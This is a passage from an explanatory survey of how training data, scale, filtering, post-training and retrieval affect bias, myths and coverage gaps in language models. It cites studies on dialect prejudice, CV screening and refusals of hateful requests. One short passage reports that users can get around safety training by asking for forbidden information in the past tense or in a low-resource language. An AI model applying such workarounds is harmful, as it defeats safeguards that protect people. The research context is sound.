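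The loss fell for every variety, but the gap did not always narrow. With each tenfold increase in computation, the gap narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canadian English, depending on the corpus, and barely changed for Singaporean English. It widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigerian English and by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. These changes are small, since even at 0.8% per step, six more tenfold increases would raise the ratio by only about 5% if the trend continued.

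Varieties that had more English-speaking internet users when linguists collected the texts tended to catch up faster. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.84, depending on the corpus. It is based on only ten varieties, and the number of internet users is a rough substitute for a variety's share of the training data.

The gap between academic subjects did narrow as the budget grew. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline did 21% worse on humanities questions than on science and mathematics questions with the smallest budget, and 12% worse with the largest. For models trained on a corpus with more scholarly and legal text, the gap shrank from 29% to less than 5%.

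Held and colleagues also enlarged the data and the model separately. When they gave a model with 40 million parameters more training tokens, its loss fell on all the varieties, but the gaps relative to American English hardly changed. When they fixed the number of tokens and enlarged the model, the gaps shifted much as they had in the main experiment.

This is among the most direct evidence on what happens when only the data grow, and it supports the premise that more text from the same mixture has the same imbalance. But a model with 40 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and may be too small to learn the rarer features of Nigerian English however much text it is trained on. A larger model might make better use of the additional pages.

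### Predicting opinions in different countries

Uneven coverage may also affect how well a model represents people's opinions. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) gave models a question from the World Values Survey and a short description of a type of person, including country, sex, age and education. They compared each model's probabilities for the possible answers with the answers of real respondents who fitted the description, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

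In the first part of the study, the researchers tested the 85 models that Held's team had trained on the same corpus, DCLM-Baseline, with different amounts of computation. Predictions improved steadily with computation, which explained 85% of the variation in the models' error.

The second part used 35 published models that differed in data, training method and size, up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers measured how closely a model's accuracy about each country's opinions tracked its general ability on common benchmarks. General ability explained 60% of the variation in accuracy for Canada but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

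They then counted mentions of each country's ten largest urban areas in a billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. The more often a country's cities appeared, the more closely accuracy about its people tracked the models' general ability. The rank correlation of 0.8, across the 17 countries and regions, is between city mentions and the strength of that relationship, not between city mentions and accuracy itself. This suggests that progress on popular benchmarks is a reasonable guide to progress on Canadian opinions but a poor guide to progress on Pakistani ones.

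Results for Myanmar did improve in the first part of the study. The error fell so regularly as computation increased that Ziems and colleagues estimate it would approach zero with about 83 times the computation of the best published model. That estimate looks too optimistic because it extends a straight line. The error is a divergence, which can't fall below zero, so the line has to flatten at some point.

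The two results for Myanmar are compatible. A model that learns more from the same corpus also learns more from the few pages about Myanmar in that corpus. But a developer can also raise benchmark scores by adding mathematics, code and synthetic exercises, which contain little about what people in Myanmar think. The study did not test this explanation.

All these models were only pretrained. The researchers did not use assistant models because post-training tends to narrow the range of opinions a model expresses, so the results may not apply to products people use.

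### Model size, stereotypes and "Unknown"

BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions, measures whether a model relies on stereotypes. A typical question mentions a man and a woman at an engineering event and asks which is the engineer. The right answer is "Unknown" unless the text identifies the engineer, as it does in some versions.

In October 2026, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, reported results for three model families. Accuracy rose with model size in each of them:

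- In Alibaba's Qwen3, it rose from 49.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 89.3% with 8 billion.
- In Google's Gemma 3, it rose from 39.4% with 1 billion to 91.9% with 12 billion.
- In SmolLM2, a family of very small models, it rose from 32.3% with 135 million to 43.3% with 1.7 billion.

Model size was not the only difference, since Google also trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text.

The researchers found no simple trend in bias as models grew. High accuracy does limit bias, because a model that answers 91.9% of questions correctly can give biased answers to at most 8.1%. Its errors may follow the stereotype, go against it, or be a needless "Unknown", and the mix can differ between models. Earlier research is also divided. Paxton and colleagues mention one 2022 study in which size explained little of the variation in fairness, and another in which larger models made fewer errors but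 showed stronger gender stereotypes.

A model may give few biased answers simply because it avoids answering. In a comparison of models with 50 compressed copies, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory, 26 copies gave fewer biased answers than their originals, and 20 of those 26 also chose "Unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In one question, the text makes clear that a Hispanic truck driver has an exclusive credit card. The original model picked the other driver, who was African. Its compressed copy answered that nobody could tell, which counts as one fewer biased answer but is still wrong.

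In the most extreme case, a compressed copy of the largest SmolLM2 model, the rate of biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and the rate of needless "Unknown" answers rose by 16, while accuracy hardly changed. These figures concern compression, not growth, but the same problem can affect any comparison between a small model and a large one.

The researchers then took the questions that a model had answered with "Unknown" and removed that option. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, larger models tended to give more anti-stereotypical answers to questions about a negative trait, and more stereotypical answers to the others. A model could produce both patterns by choosing the same person whichever question it is asked. For example, if the questions mention a grandfather and his grandson, a model that always names the grandson goes against the stereotype when asked who struggled with a phone, and follows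 it when asked who found the phone easy. The two answers cancel out in an average over both questions, so the model looks unbiased.

### Larger models with less even protection

Assistants are supposed to refuse requests for hateful text, whichever group it targets. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused disguised requests for such text about 16 minority groups. They tested models of different sizes within each family.

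The average refusal rate rose from 2% in the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 16% in the one with 32 billion. The standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. The larger model refused 31% of the requests that targeted Black people, but only 8% of those about people with physical disabilities and 7% of those about people with mental disabilities.

Part of the wider spread follows from the higher average, since a model that refuses almost nothing leaves all groups equally unprotected. But the standard deviation grew faster than the average, from about a fifth of it to nearly two-fifths. Even the least protected groups seem to have gained something from the larger model, though much less than others did.

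Larger models do not have to turn out this way. Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters refused 36% of the requests, more than twice the rate of the largest Qwen3 model tested, and its spread was slightly smaller, at 0.059. Models learn to refuse mainly during post-training, so the difference probably reflects what each developer trained for. Brito and colleagues suspect that larger models learn to protect the groups most prominent in American public debate. That fits the ranking of the groups, but the researchers did not examine the training data.

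### Leading models in 2026

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, with most major releases. Readers cannot use these cards to separate the effects of data, model size and computation, because all three may change between releases, as may post-training, and developers rarely disclose by how much.

Anthropic's cards show little change in bias. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to its previous models on prompts about bias and integrity. It reported the same of Sonnet 5. In September, it described Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety evaluations, which include bias and integrity, as mixed compared with Mythos 5's. General progress evidently did not bring a clear improvement on these tests, though earlier models may already have scored too well to improve much.

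Results on factual tests depend heavily on how often a model declines to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a test that asks in one language about facts documented mainly in another. The model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly, the lowest rate among the models compared, and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, about 27% of its attempted answers were wrong. The low error rate therefore comes largely from answering "Unsure", and the model still lacked, or could not retrieve, many of the facts.

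Another test in the card uses questions that contain a false assumption, as TruthfulQA does. Mythos Preview handled 80.0% of them honestly, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

OpenAI's results are harder to judge. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra gives "barely any details about the evaluation" that OpenAI uses to measure hallucination, and does not state the number of test items. Having fewer items makes the measured error rate less precise. A measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7% if the test has 100 questions, and between about 1.7% and 2.3% if it has 10,000.

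### What a near-perfect bias score leaves unmeasured

A model that scores close to 100% on BBQ can recognise when a short text doesn't contain the answer, but people rarely give an assistant a question with three options, one of them "Unknown". If someone asks for a story about a nurse, the model has to make up a character, and there is no correct answer. A model can pass every question about nurses on BBQ and still make nearly every nurse in its stories a woman. Paxton and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Emilio Ferrara in which compressed models did well on multiple-choice bias tests but gave more stereotypical answers in open-ended writing.

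Some bias is visible only across many conversations. Suppose a model writes job references for a thousand people and describes the women as "warm" and the men as "brilliant" somewhat more often than their records justify. Each reference may look fine by itself. To find the pattern, a tester would have to request many references, changing only the name, and compare them, which takes more time and money than marking multiple-choice answers.

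BBQ's 11 categories also reflect American concerns and leave out others, such as caste.

A bias score from a single version of the instructions may also partly reflect that version's wording. Paxton and colleagues tested every model with five versions, and the change in biased answers went in the same direction under all five for only 14 of the 50 compressed copies.

Rare failures also add up when many people use a model. An error rate of 0.1% looks excellent on a benchmark, but it means 1,000 errors in every million answers. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the section on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The caution states that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, which is also true of bias tests.

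### Which defects shrink, persist or become less even

Growth helps most when a model's problem is a lack of knowledge or skill. It helps much less when the training text clearly supports the wrong answer, since a larger model learns that answer too. Results may improve for groups with little training text even as the gap between them and other groups widens. The table includes three results from earlier sections, on invented references, mathematical errors and the early stages of training.

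| Defect | What grew | Effect of growth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors about rarely mentioned subjects | Model size | Shrink | Smith's test of academic references in 38 models |
| Weaker results in the humanities than in science | Computation | Shrink | Held and colleagues, three corpora |
| Contradictions with scattered errors | Model size | Shrink | Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, small models |
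| Contradictions with one shared error | Model size | Persist | The same experiments |
| Popular myths | Model size | Persist without further training or better text | Lin and colleagues, models from 2019 to 2022 |
| Stereotypes in sentence pairs | Training tokens, in one run | Rise early, then level off | Yahia's study of saved models |
| Stereotypical answers on BBQ | Mainly model size | No simple trend | Paxton and colleagues, up to 12 billion parameters |
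| Gaps between varieties of English | Data alone | Persist | Held and colleagues, one very small model |
| Gaps between varieties of English | Computation or model size | Less even: some narrow, others widen | Held and colleagues, ten varieties |
| Weak protection against hateful requests | Model size | Shrinks on average, but less evenly | Brito and colleagues, clearest in Qwen3 |

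## Attempts to correct the corpus and the model

Scaling leaves several of these defects in place, so developers also try to remove them directly. They can change the corpus before training, retrain the finished model, or give the model documents to consult while it answers. A method that reduces insults may have no effect on myths, and most methods have side effects.

### Deleting pages that contain listed words

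The word list that Google's researchers applied to C4 was originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. To see what it had removed, Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the filter. The filter had removed 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the tokens, reducing them from 198 billion to 156 billion. The removed pages were much longer than average, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

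The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Groups with mainly sexual content held only 31% of the pages, and others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Mentions of sexual orientations were more strongly linked with removal than mentions of other identities. The researchers read a small sample of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

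Dodge and colleagues also used a classifier trained on tweets to estimate each page's variety of English. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus. By the same figures, it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list, so the list worsened an existing shortage. Because the classifier was trained on tweets, it may miss African American English in longer, more formal writing.

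In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people listed in a public database. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Pornography explains part of the gap, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation that filters for harmful content removed most often among Western women. Across all groups, women's share of mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%.

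Filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. The most common matches for C4's list were sexual words, while a second list mostly matched terms connected with race. Some of the second list's matches were plainly mistakes, because it included the phrase "married to".

### Ranking pages by quality

Quality classifiers compare each page with examples that developers consider good. OpenAI used one to select web text for GPT-3. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that classifier from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary Common Crawl text, then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

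Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. With other factors held constant, a school in an entirely urban county scored about 7 percentage points higher than one in an entirely rural county, and a doubling of local house prices added 1 point. Together, the measured characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

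Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the classifier's scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated highly for reliability and its scores for 7,700 articles from outlets they rated poorly. On essays from an English exam, its scores were related far more strongly to the topic than to the examiners' marks. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than essays about travelling in a group.

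Text with a high quality score can also contain toxic language. One quality filter that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, which was trained on popular web pages, removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that the harm filters had flagged. It also removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, raising women's share from 21.5% to 24.7%.

Researchers still use this kind of selection. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the top-scoring 10% of pages in each language. In tests on French, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that changing the random sample of good text given to the classifier affected benchmark scores more than changing the language model's random seed. It concludes that the choice of examples strongly influences which subjects remain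 in the data. Such filters can still reduce stereotypes, as the strictest educational filter among the 25 data recipes did on one of two tests.

### Removing toxic text, or keeping some of it

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested whether toxic text causes bias by training small models on a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. This is good evidence that the toxic sentences contributed to the bias, at least in small models.

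The researchers also had a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the larger model may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. The rewrites may also have kept some of the prejudice along with the meaning, since a polite sentence can still say that women cannot drive.

Developers can remove a bad passage without discarding the whole page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to prevent models from learning medicine. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. It also worked better as models grew. In the largest models, it reduced medical ability about as much as cutting the training computation to 1/7,000 would. The method might avoid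 much of the collateral damage from C4's word list, but only if someone can mark the harmful tokens, and some text, such as an accurate sentence about the sex of past American presidents, contains no objectionable tokens.

Some toxic text may also be worth keeping. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried to make each version less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, for models trained with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text.

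| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts some of the model's internal values while it writes, along a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts. Pushing against toxicity then disturbs those concepts as well. They measure the overlap as

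entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1 inside the network. The value is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with or is exactly opposite to another. A network with fewer dimensions than concepts cannot keep all the values at 0. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

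In the model trained on 4chan text, strong steering raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. When toxic text exceeded 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, although they remained less toxic than the steered model trained only on C4.

This is consistent with the result from *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, because Li's uncorrected model became more toxic. The benefit appeared only after correction, and anyone who can download a model's parameters can leave the correction out. Because the experiment measured toxic language, it does not show that keeping sexist text would help remove assumptions about nurses.

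### Rebalancing and rewriting the text

Developers can also try to change the proportions in a corpus by adding or repeating text. In the samples from Common Crawl, each mention of women would have to count about 3.7 times for the total to equal mentions of men. Repeating pages also repeats their descriptions of women, so balancing the counts can leave the associations with nursing and housework intact. Another method targets those associations directly by adding copies of sentences with "he" and "she" exchanged, but this creates false sentences when the original describes a real person.

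Developers can't yet choose a model's bias by setting the proportions in its training data. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator meant to show women in each profession at the same rate as in official labour statistics. They report that giving women that share of the training pictures is not enough, and that no known training method reliably produces the desired result. One reason is that models can amplify imbalances in their training data.

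Synthetic text offers more control and can make up for a shortage of web pages. Hindi, for example, is one of the world's most spoken languages but is not among the 20 most common in Common Crawl. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) used existing language models to generate a corpus of about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. Most of the corpus consists of web documents rewritten as textbooks, stories, blog posts and other forms.

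The researchers measured bias by training word embeddings on the text and applying the association test that Caliskan and colleagues had adapted for embeddings. For Hindu and Muslim terms in Hindi, the effect size was 1.43 in the source web pages and 1.14 in the textbook-style text based on them. The rewriting reduced the measured bias by about a fifth, but an effect size of 1.14 is still large. Two other parts of the corpus scored higher, with gender bias reaching 1.58 in the stories and religious bias 1.73 in the how-to articles. Caste bias reached 1.09 in text written from the viewpoint of invented people.

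Manoj and colleagues then tried a more targeted correction. For each religious term, they replaced about 20 stereotyped passages with passages that reversed the associations, linking Islam with good qualities and Hinduism with bad ones. The effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29. This drop of 0.05 is weak evidence that the edits worked, because their two measurements of Hindi textbook-style text, 1.14 and 1.34, differed by 0.20. Reversing a stereotype also adds a new insult to the corpus, which describing both religions by the same qualities would avoid.

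All these scores come from embeddings of the text, so they do not show whether a language model trained on it would be less biased. The researchers trained billion-parameter models to test general ability. Models trained on the synthetic text scored similarly to those trained on web text on most benchmarks, but worse on two of the six Indian-language tests in one experiment.

The corpus also increases the amount of text in Indian languages much more than the range of sources. About four-fifths of it is translated from English or based on English documents, although the researchers deliberately included English pages about India. A model trained on such a corpus can learn more Telugu without learning much of what Telugu speakers have written. Synthetic text can also contribute to model collapse if it replaces the original pages.

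### Labelling documents by source

Developers can keep unreliable pages in the training data and label every document with its source. In the earlier medical example, a model had to tell medical pages from forum posts by their wording. If each document began with its web address or a reliability rating, the model could use that label even when the wording did not reveal the source. Developers could then put a reliable source's label before every question, so that the model would favour answers found in such sources.

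This would keep the forum posts available for learning slang, opinions and everyday problems. It could also help with text that sounds more reliable than it is, such as a conspiracy theory in the style of a scientific paper. But someone has to judge the sources to rate them, and a web address is informative only if the site is fairly consistent. Labels also do not help when good newspapers repeat a myth.

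Two earlier experiments with artificial data, Joshi's with named authors and Krasheninnikov's with random strings, suggest that the basic mechanism can work, although the second found only a small effect. Li and colleagues also tested toxicity labels as a comparison for their own method. One scheme put a numerical toxicity score before each training text, and another stated in words whether the text was toxic. At test time, the prompt contained the label for harmless text. Compared with ordinary training on C4, the numerical labels lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0, and the verbal labels lowered it to 19.0. On a set of unfinished sentences chosen to provoke toxic endings, the score fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with numerical labels and 30.1 with verbal ones. Perhaps an offensive opening is a stronger cue than the label. A source label could fail in the same way if a question is worded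 like a post from a conspiracy forum.

### Correcting the model after pretraining

Post-training can remove open prejudice but leave a less visible form in place. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found evidence of this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024). They tested five kinds of language model, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on texts in African American English and standard American English. In one set, each pair of texts had the same meaning. They asked the models to describe the writer or make a decision about them, without mentioning race.

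The newer models gave mostly positive descriptions of Black people when asked about them directly, but when shown only text in African American English, they linked its speakers with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary criminal trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In a hypothetical murder case, they sentenced 27.7% and 22.8% to death, respectively.

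Training on human feedback widened the contrast between what the models said about Black people and how they judged the dialect. This is probably because raters can easily recognize an insulting answer about race, but can't tell from a single answer that the model would have suggested a better job if the same content had been written in another dialect. Feedback that compares the answers to both versions might reduce the bias. The models Hofmann tested are now several generations old, so the results do not show how large the effect is in the leading models of 2026.

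Biderman and colleagues argue against leaving problems to be fixed after pretraining. They mention OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly drew white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model unchanged. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as apes. After years of trying to fix the problem, Google stopped the software from recognizing primates.

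They also cite evidence that safety training is fragile. Further training on harmless data can weaken it, and users can get around it by asking for forbidden information in the past tense or in a language with little training text. They propose instead to study how unwanted behaviour develops, so that developers can predict it and intervene early. For example, if saved copies of a model showed a bias emerging, developers could change the data for the rest of the training run.

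A practical argument for post-training is that people are already using these models, and developers can correct a finished model much faster than they can repeat pretraining. Biderman and colleagues accept that such corrections are often necessary. Their proposal is mainly a research programme, since developers can't yet set a model's bias through its data.

Post-training can also matter more than filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well to the training data, then compared models trained with and without ordinary web text about AI. Removing the web text gave small improvements in most settings, but the difference largely disappeared after post-training. The tests measured harmful behaviour by AI systems, not social bias, so the same may not hold for stereotypes. The case for post-training is stronger for popular myths, as the experiments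 with Alpaca showed.

### Giving the model documents to consult

Retrieval supplies a model with information without retraining it. Software searches for documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. This suits facts that have changed, since a page about the 2026 World Cup final can correct the answers of a model trained before the match. However, the search may also return pages with the same falsehoods and contradictions as the training data.

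In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) tested this with 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They assembled 920 pairs of web documents, many from an unfiltered version of C4. In each pair, one document agreed with the scientific evidence and the other contradicted it. The table shows how often four models answered correctly.

| Model | No document | Correct document | Wrong document | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first |
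|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

A wrong document lowered the accuracy of every model in the table. All four then scored below 73.5%, the accuracy a program would get by answering "no" for every pair. Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra medical training, which made it much better at using correct documents and resisting wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave each model a wrong document on questions it had answered correctly without one, Llama switched to the wrong answer 58.7% of the time and Meditron 31.9%.

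Conflicting documents did not harm every model. GPT-4o was more accurate with both a correct and an incorrect document than with neither, but its accuracy was 13 points lower when the incorrect one came first, even though the order does not indicate which is correct.

The prompts told the models to answer "yes" or "no" based on the supplied text, so a model could not respond that the sources disagreed or that one looked unreliable. In this respect the test is harsher than ordinary use. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

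In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) examined whether newer models report disagreements when they are free to do so. They gave three models contradictory documents on 100 controversial subjects and asked for three-paragraph reports. Software split each report into claims and checked every claim against every document. A claim counted as conflicted if at least one document supported it and at least one contradicted it.

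Asking models for balance evidently made little difference. In the reports by GPT-5.4 mini, 51.3% of the claims were conflicted. An instruction to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement lowered this only to 50.4%, and more detailed instructions lowered it to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed instructions raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%. The measure may exaggerate the problem, because a report that attributes opposite views to two sources can be counted as making two conflicted claims, but half is still a high share.

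Pointing out specific conflicts helped more. Liu and colleagues had four models answer TruthfulQA questions using ten documents from Google Search, then showed them the conflicts that software had found and let them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. On the questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other three models gained 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. Checking every claim against every document takes extra computation, which grows quickly for long answers.

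A model can detect that sources conflict and still choose the wrong one. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer when several documents contradicted it. When most sources are wrong, they can mislead a model whether it retrieves them or was trained on them. In a small trial, asking a model to judge the documents' trustworthiness before answering added only 0.16 points.

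### Which remedy suits which defect

Deletion is suitable for insults and open prejudice if the filter removes sentences or passages and its developers check whose writing it discards. It works poorly against false statements, since the quality classifier that Gururangan and colleagues tested gave reliable and unreliable news the same scores. For well-known myths, there is better evidence for post-training on correct answers. Developers cannot do this for every obscure falsehood, but they can train a model to abstain when it lacks a fact.

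Models should use retrieval for outdated and rarely stated facts, ideally from maintained sources. When those sources disagree, the model should mention the disagreement, but a general instruction is not enough to make current models do this reliably. Source labels could help a model weigh conflicting pages during training, but the evidence for them is still indirect.

Correcting poor coverage of a language or region requires new text, and text by local writers adds more than translations from English. Historical bias is the hardest defect to correct in the corpus because the sentences that contain it may be true and useful. Post-training can teach a model when to use a statistic about nurses and when to ignore it, at least in the tasks that developers include. Paired tests like Hofmann's can find cases they missed.

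## Who is harmed, and who can inspect the data

The harm from a biased output depends on what people do with it. An employer who lets a model rank applications may reject a qualified person. Someone who asks a model for a story may find their religion treated as a threat. Researchers call the rejection a harm of allocation, a category that also includes being denied a loan or medical treatment. The story is a harm of representation, in which a system demeans a group or leaves it out. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, popularised the distinction in a 2017 lecture.

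### A job application and an unfinished joke

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan measured a possible harm of allocation in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They added names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women to more than 500 real CVs. Three language models scored how well each CV matched job descriptions in nine occupations. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. Since the rest of each CV stayed the same, the names must have caused the difference.

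The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, not applicants, so it doesn't show how many people would lose an interview. No employer acted on the scores, and the three models are all versions of Mistral 7B, so they probably share its biases. But the set-up resembles real screening software, and a bias in one popular model could affect applicants at every company that uses the model.

In the best-known case of representation, Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations involved violence (*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, 2021). Putting flattering words about Muslims before the opening cut the share to 20% at best, which was still higher than for other religious groups. GPT-3 had not been through the post-training that current assistants receive, so these figures are weak evidence about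 the models of 2026. However, Brito and colleagues still found uneven treatment when they tested newer models with hateful requests.

Erasure is harder to document than insult because nobody sees the missing text. When C4's word list removed harmless pages about same-sex marriage, models trained on C4 had less text on the subject to learn from, but no user received an offensive answer as a result.

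### Birhane's wider argument

Birhane's audits found hateful captions in web datasets and racist labels from the models trained on them. Birhane argues in philosophical work that a better filter would not fix the underlying problem. *Algorithmic injustice* (Patterns, 2021) proposes a relational ethics, which treats people as formed by their relations with others. It draws on Black feminist thought and on ubuntu, a southern African tradition in which a person becomes a person through other people. Birhane contrasts this with a tradition going back to Descartes, in which an observer can know the world without taking part in it.

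Birhane ranks understanding above prediction, and the difference matters when data describe people. Suppose a bank's records show that residents of one district often default on loans. A model can predict these defaults accurately. A researcher taking a relational approach would ask why they happen, and might find that banks had refused the district cheap credit for decades, leaving residents with expensive loans that were harder to repay. The researcher would ask the residents first, because they are most affected and may know things that the records omit.

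The example also involves historical bias, because the records accurately reflect an unequal history. Suresh and Guttag ask which patterns a model should reproduce. Birhane also asks who has the power to decide that, and whether anyone should build the model at all. On this view, fairness has no fixed definition for engineers to satisfy, because norms and power relations change. Even if a developer ensured that changing the name on a CV didn't change its score, applicants would still have no say in whether software ranks them or how to appeal.

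In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and five colleagues studied the priorities behind such decisions. They chose 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. For each paper, they recorded the values that the writers cited as strengths of their own work. Performance, generalisation and efficiency were among the most common. Only 15 papers explained how the project met a need in society, and only one discussed possible negative effects. Birhane's team also found closer ties to large technology companies in the later papers.

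These counts describe what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they cared about. Many of the papers presented general methods with no specific application, so it is not surprising that they did not discuss harm. NeurIPS began asking for broader impact statements in 2020, after the period the study covers. Still, the pattern fits a field that judges a dataset mainly by the benchmark scores of models trained on it.

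Birhane founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin in 2024, with support from the MacArthur Foundation, which has given $400,000. According to the lab's *Our Work*, it is developing a framework for audits that protect the most marginalised people and draw on their values and knowledge. The lab also studies how AI companies influence regulation, and it grades the documents in which developers describe their training data.

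### Objections and replies

An engineer could reasonably complain that this diagnosis gives them little to act on. *Algorithmic injustice* offers critical reflection rather than solutions, while a team preparing a corpus must soon decide which pages to keep. Some of Birhane's work has led to action, such as MIT's withdrawal of Tiny Images. The approach also suggests practical steps, such as asking affected people which tests to run or giving rejected applicants a way to appeal. Most of these decisions are up to managers and lawmakers, which is part of Birhane's point. But starting from those most affected does not settle what to do when they disagree. Some members of a group may want every slur against it removed from a corpus, while others may want to keep texts in which the group has reclaimed a slur.

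Partial repairs also help people now, before anyone has addressed the causes of the bias. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 100 Black applicants a year and a correction halves that number, 50 more people get interviews each year. A defender of Birhane can reply that a repaired tool may spread. If three times as many employers adopt it because a vendor advertises it as fair, it will wrongly reject 150 people a year, which is worse only if the recruiters it replaces would have wrongly rejected fewer. The argument for partial repairs is sound as far as it goes, and repairs can do a lot of good even if Birhane is right that they can't settle the matter. Someone has to compare each repair with what people would otherwise face.

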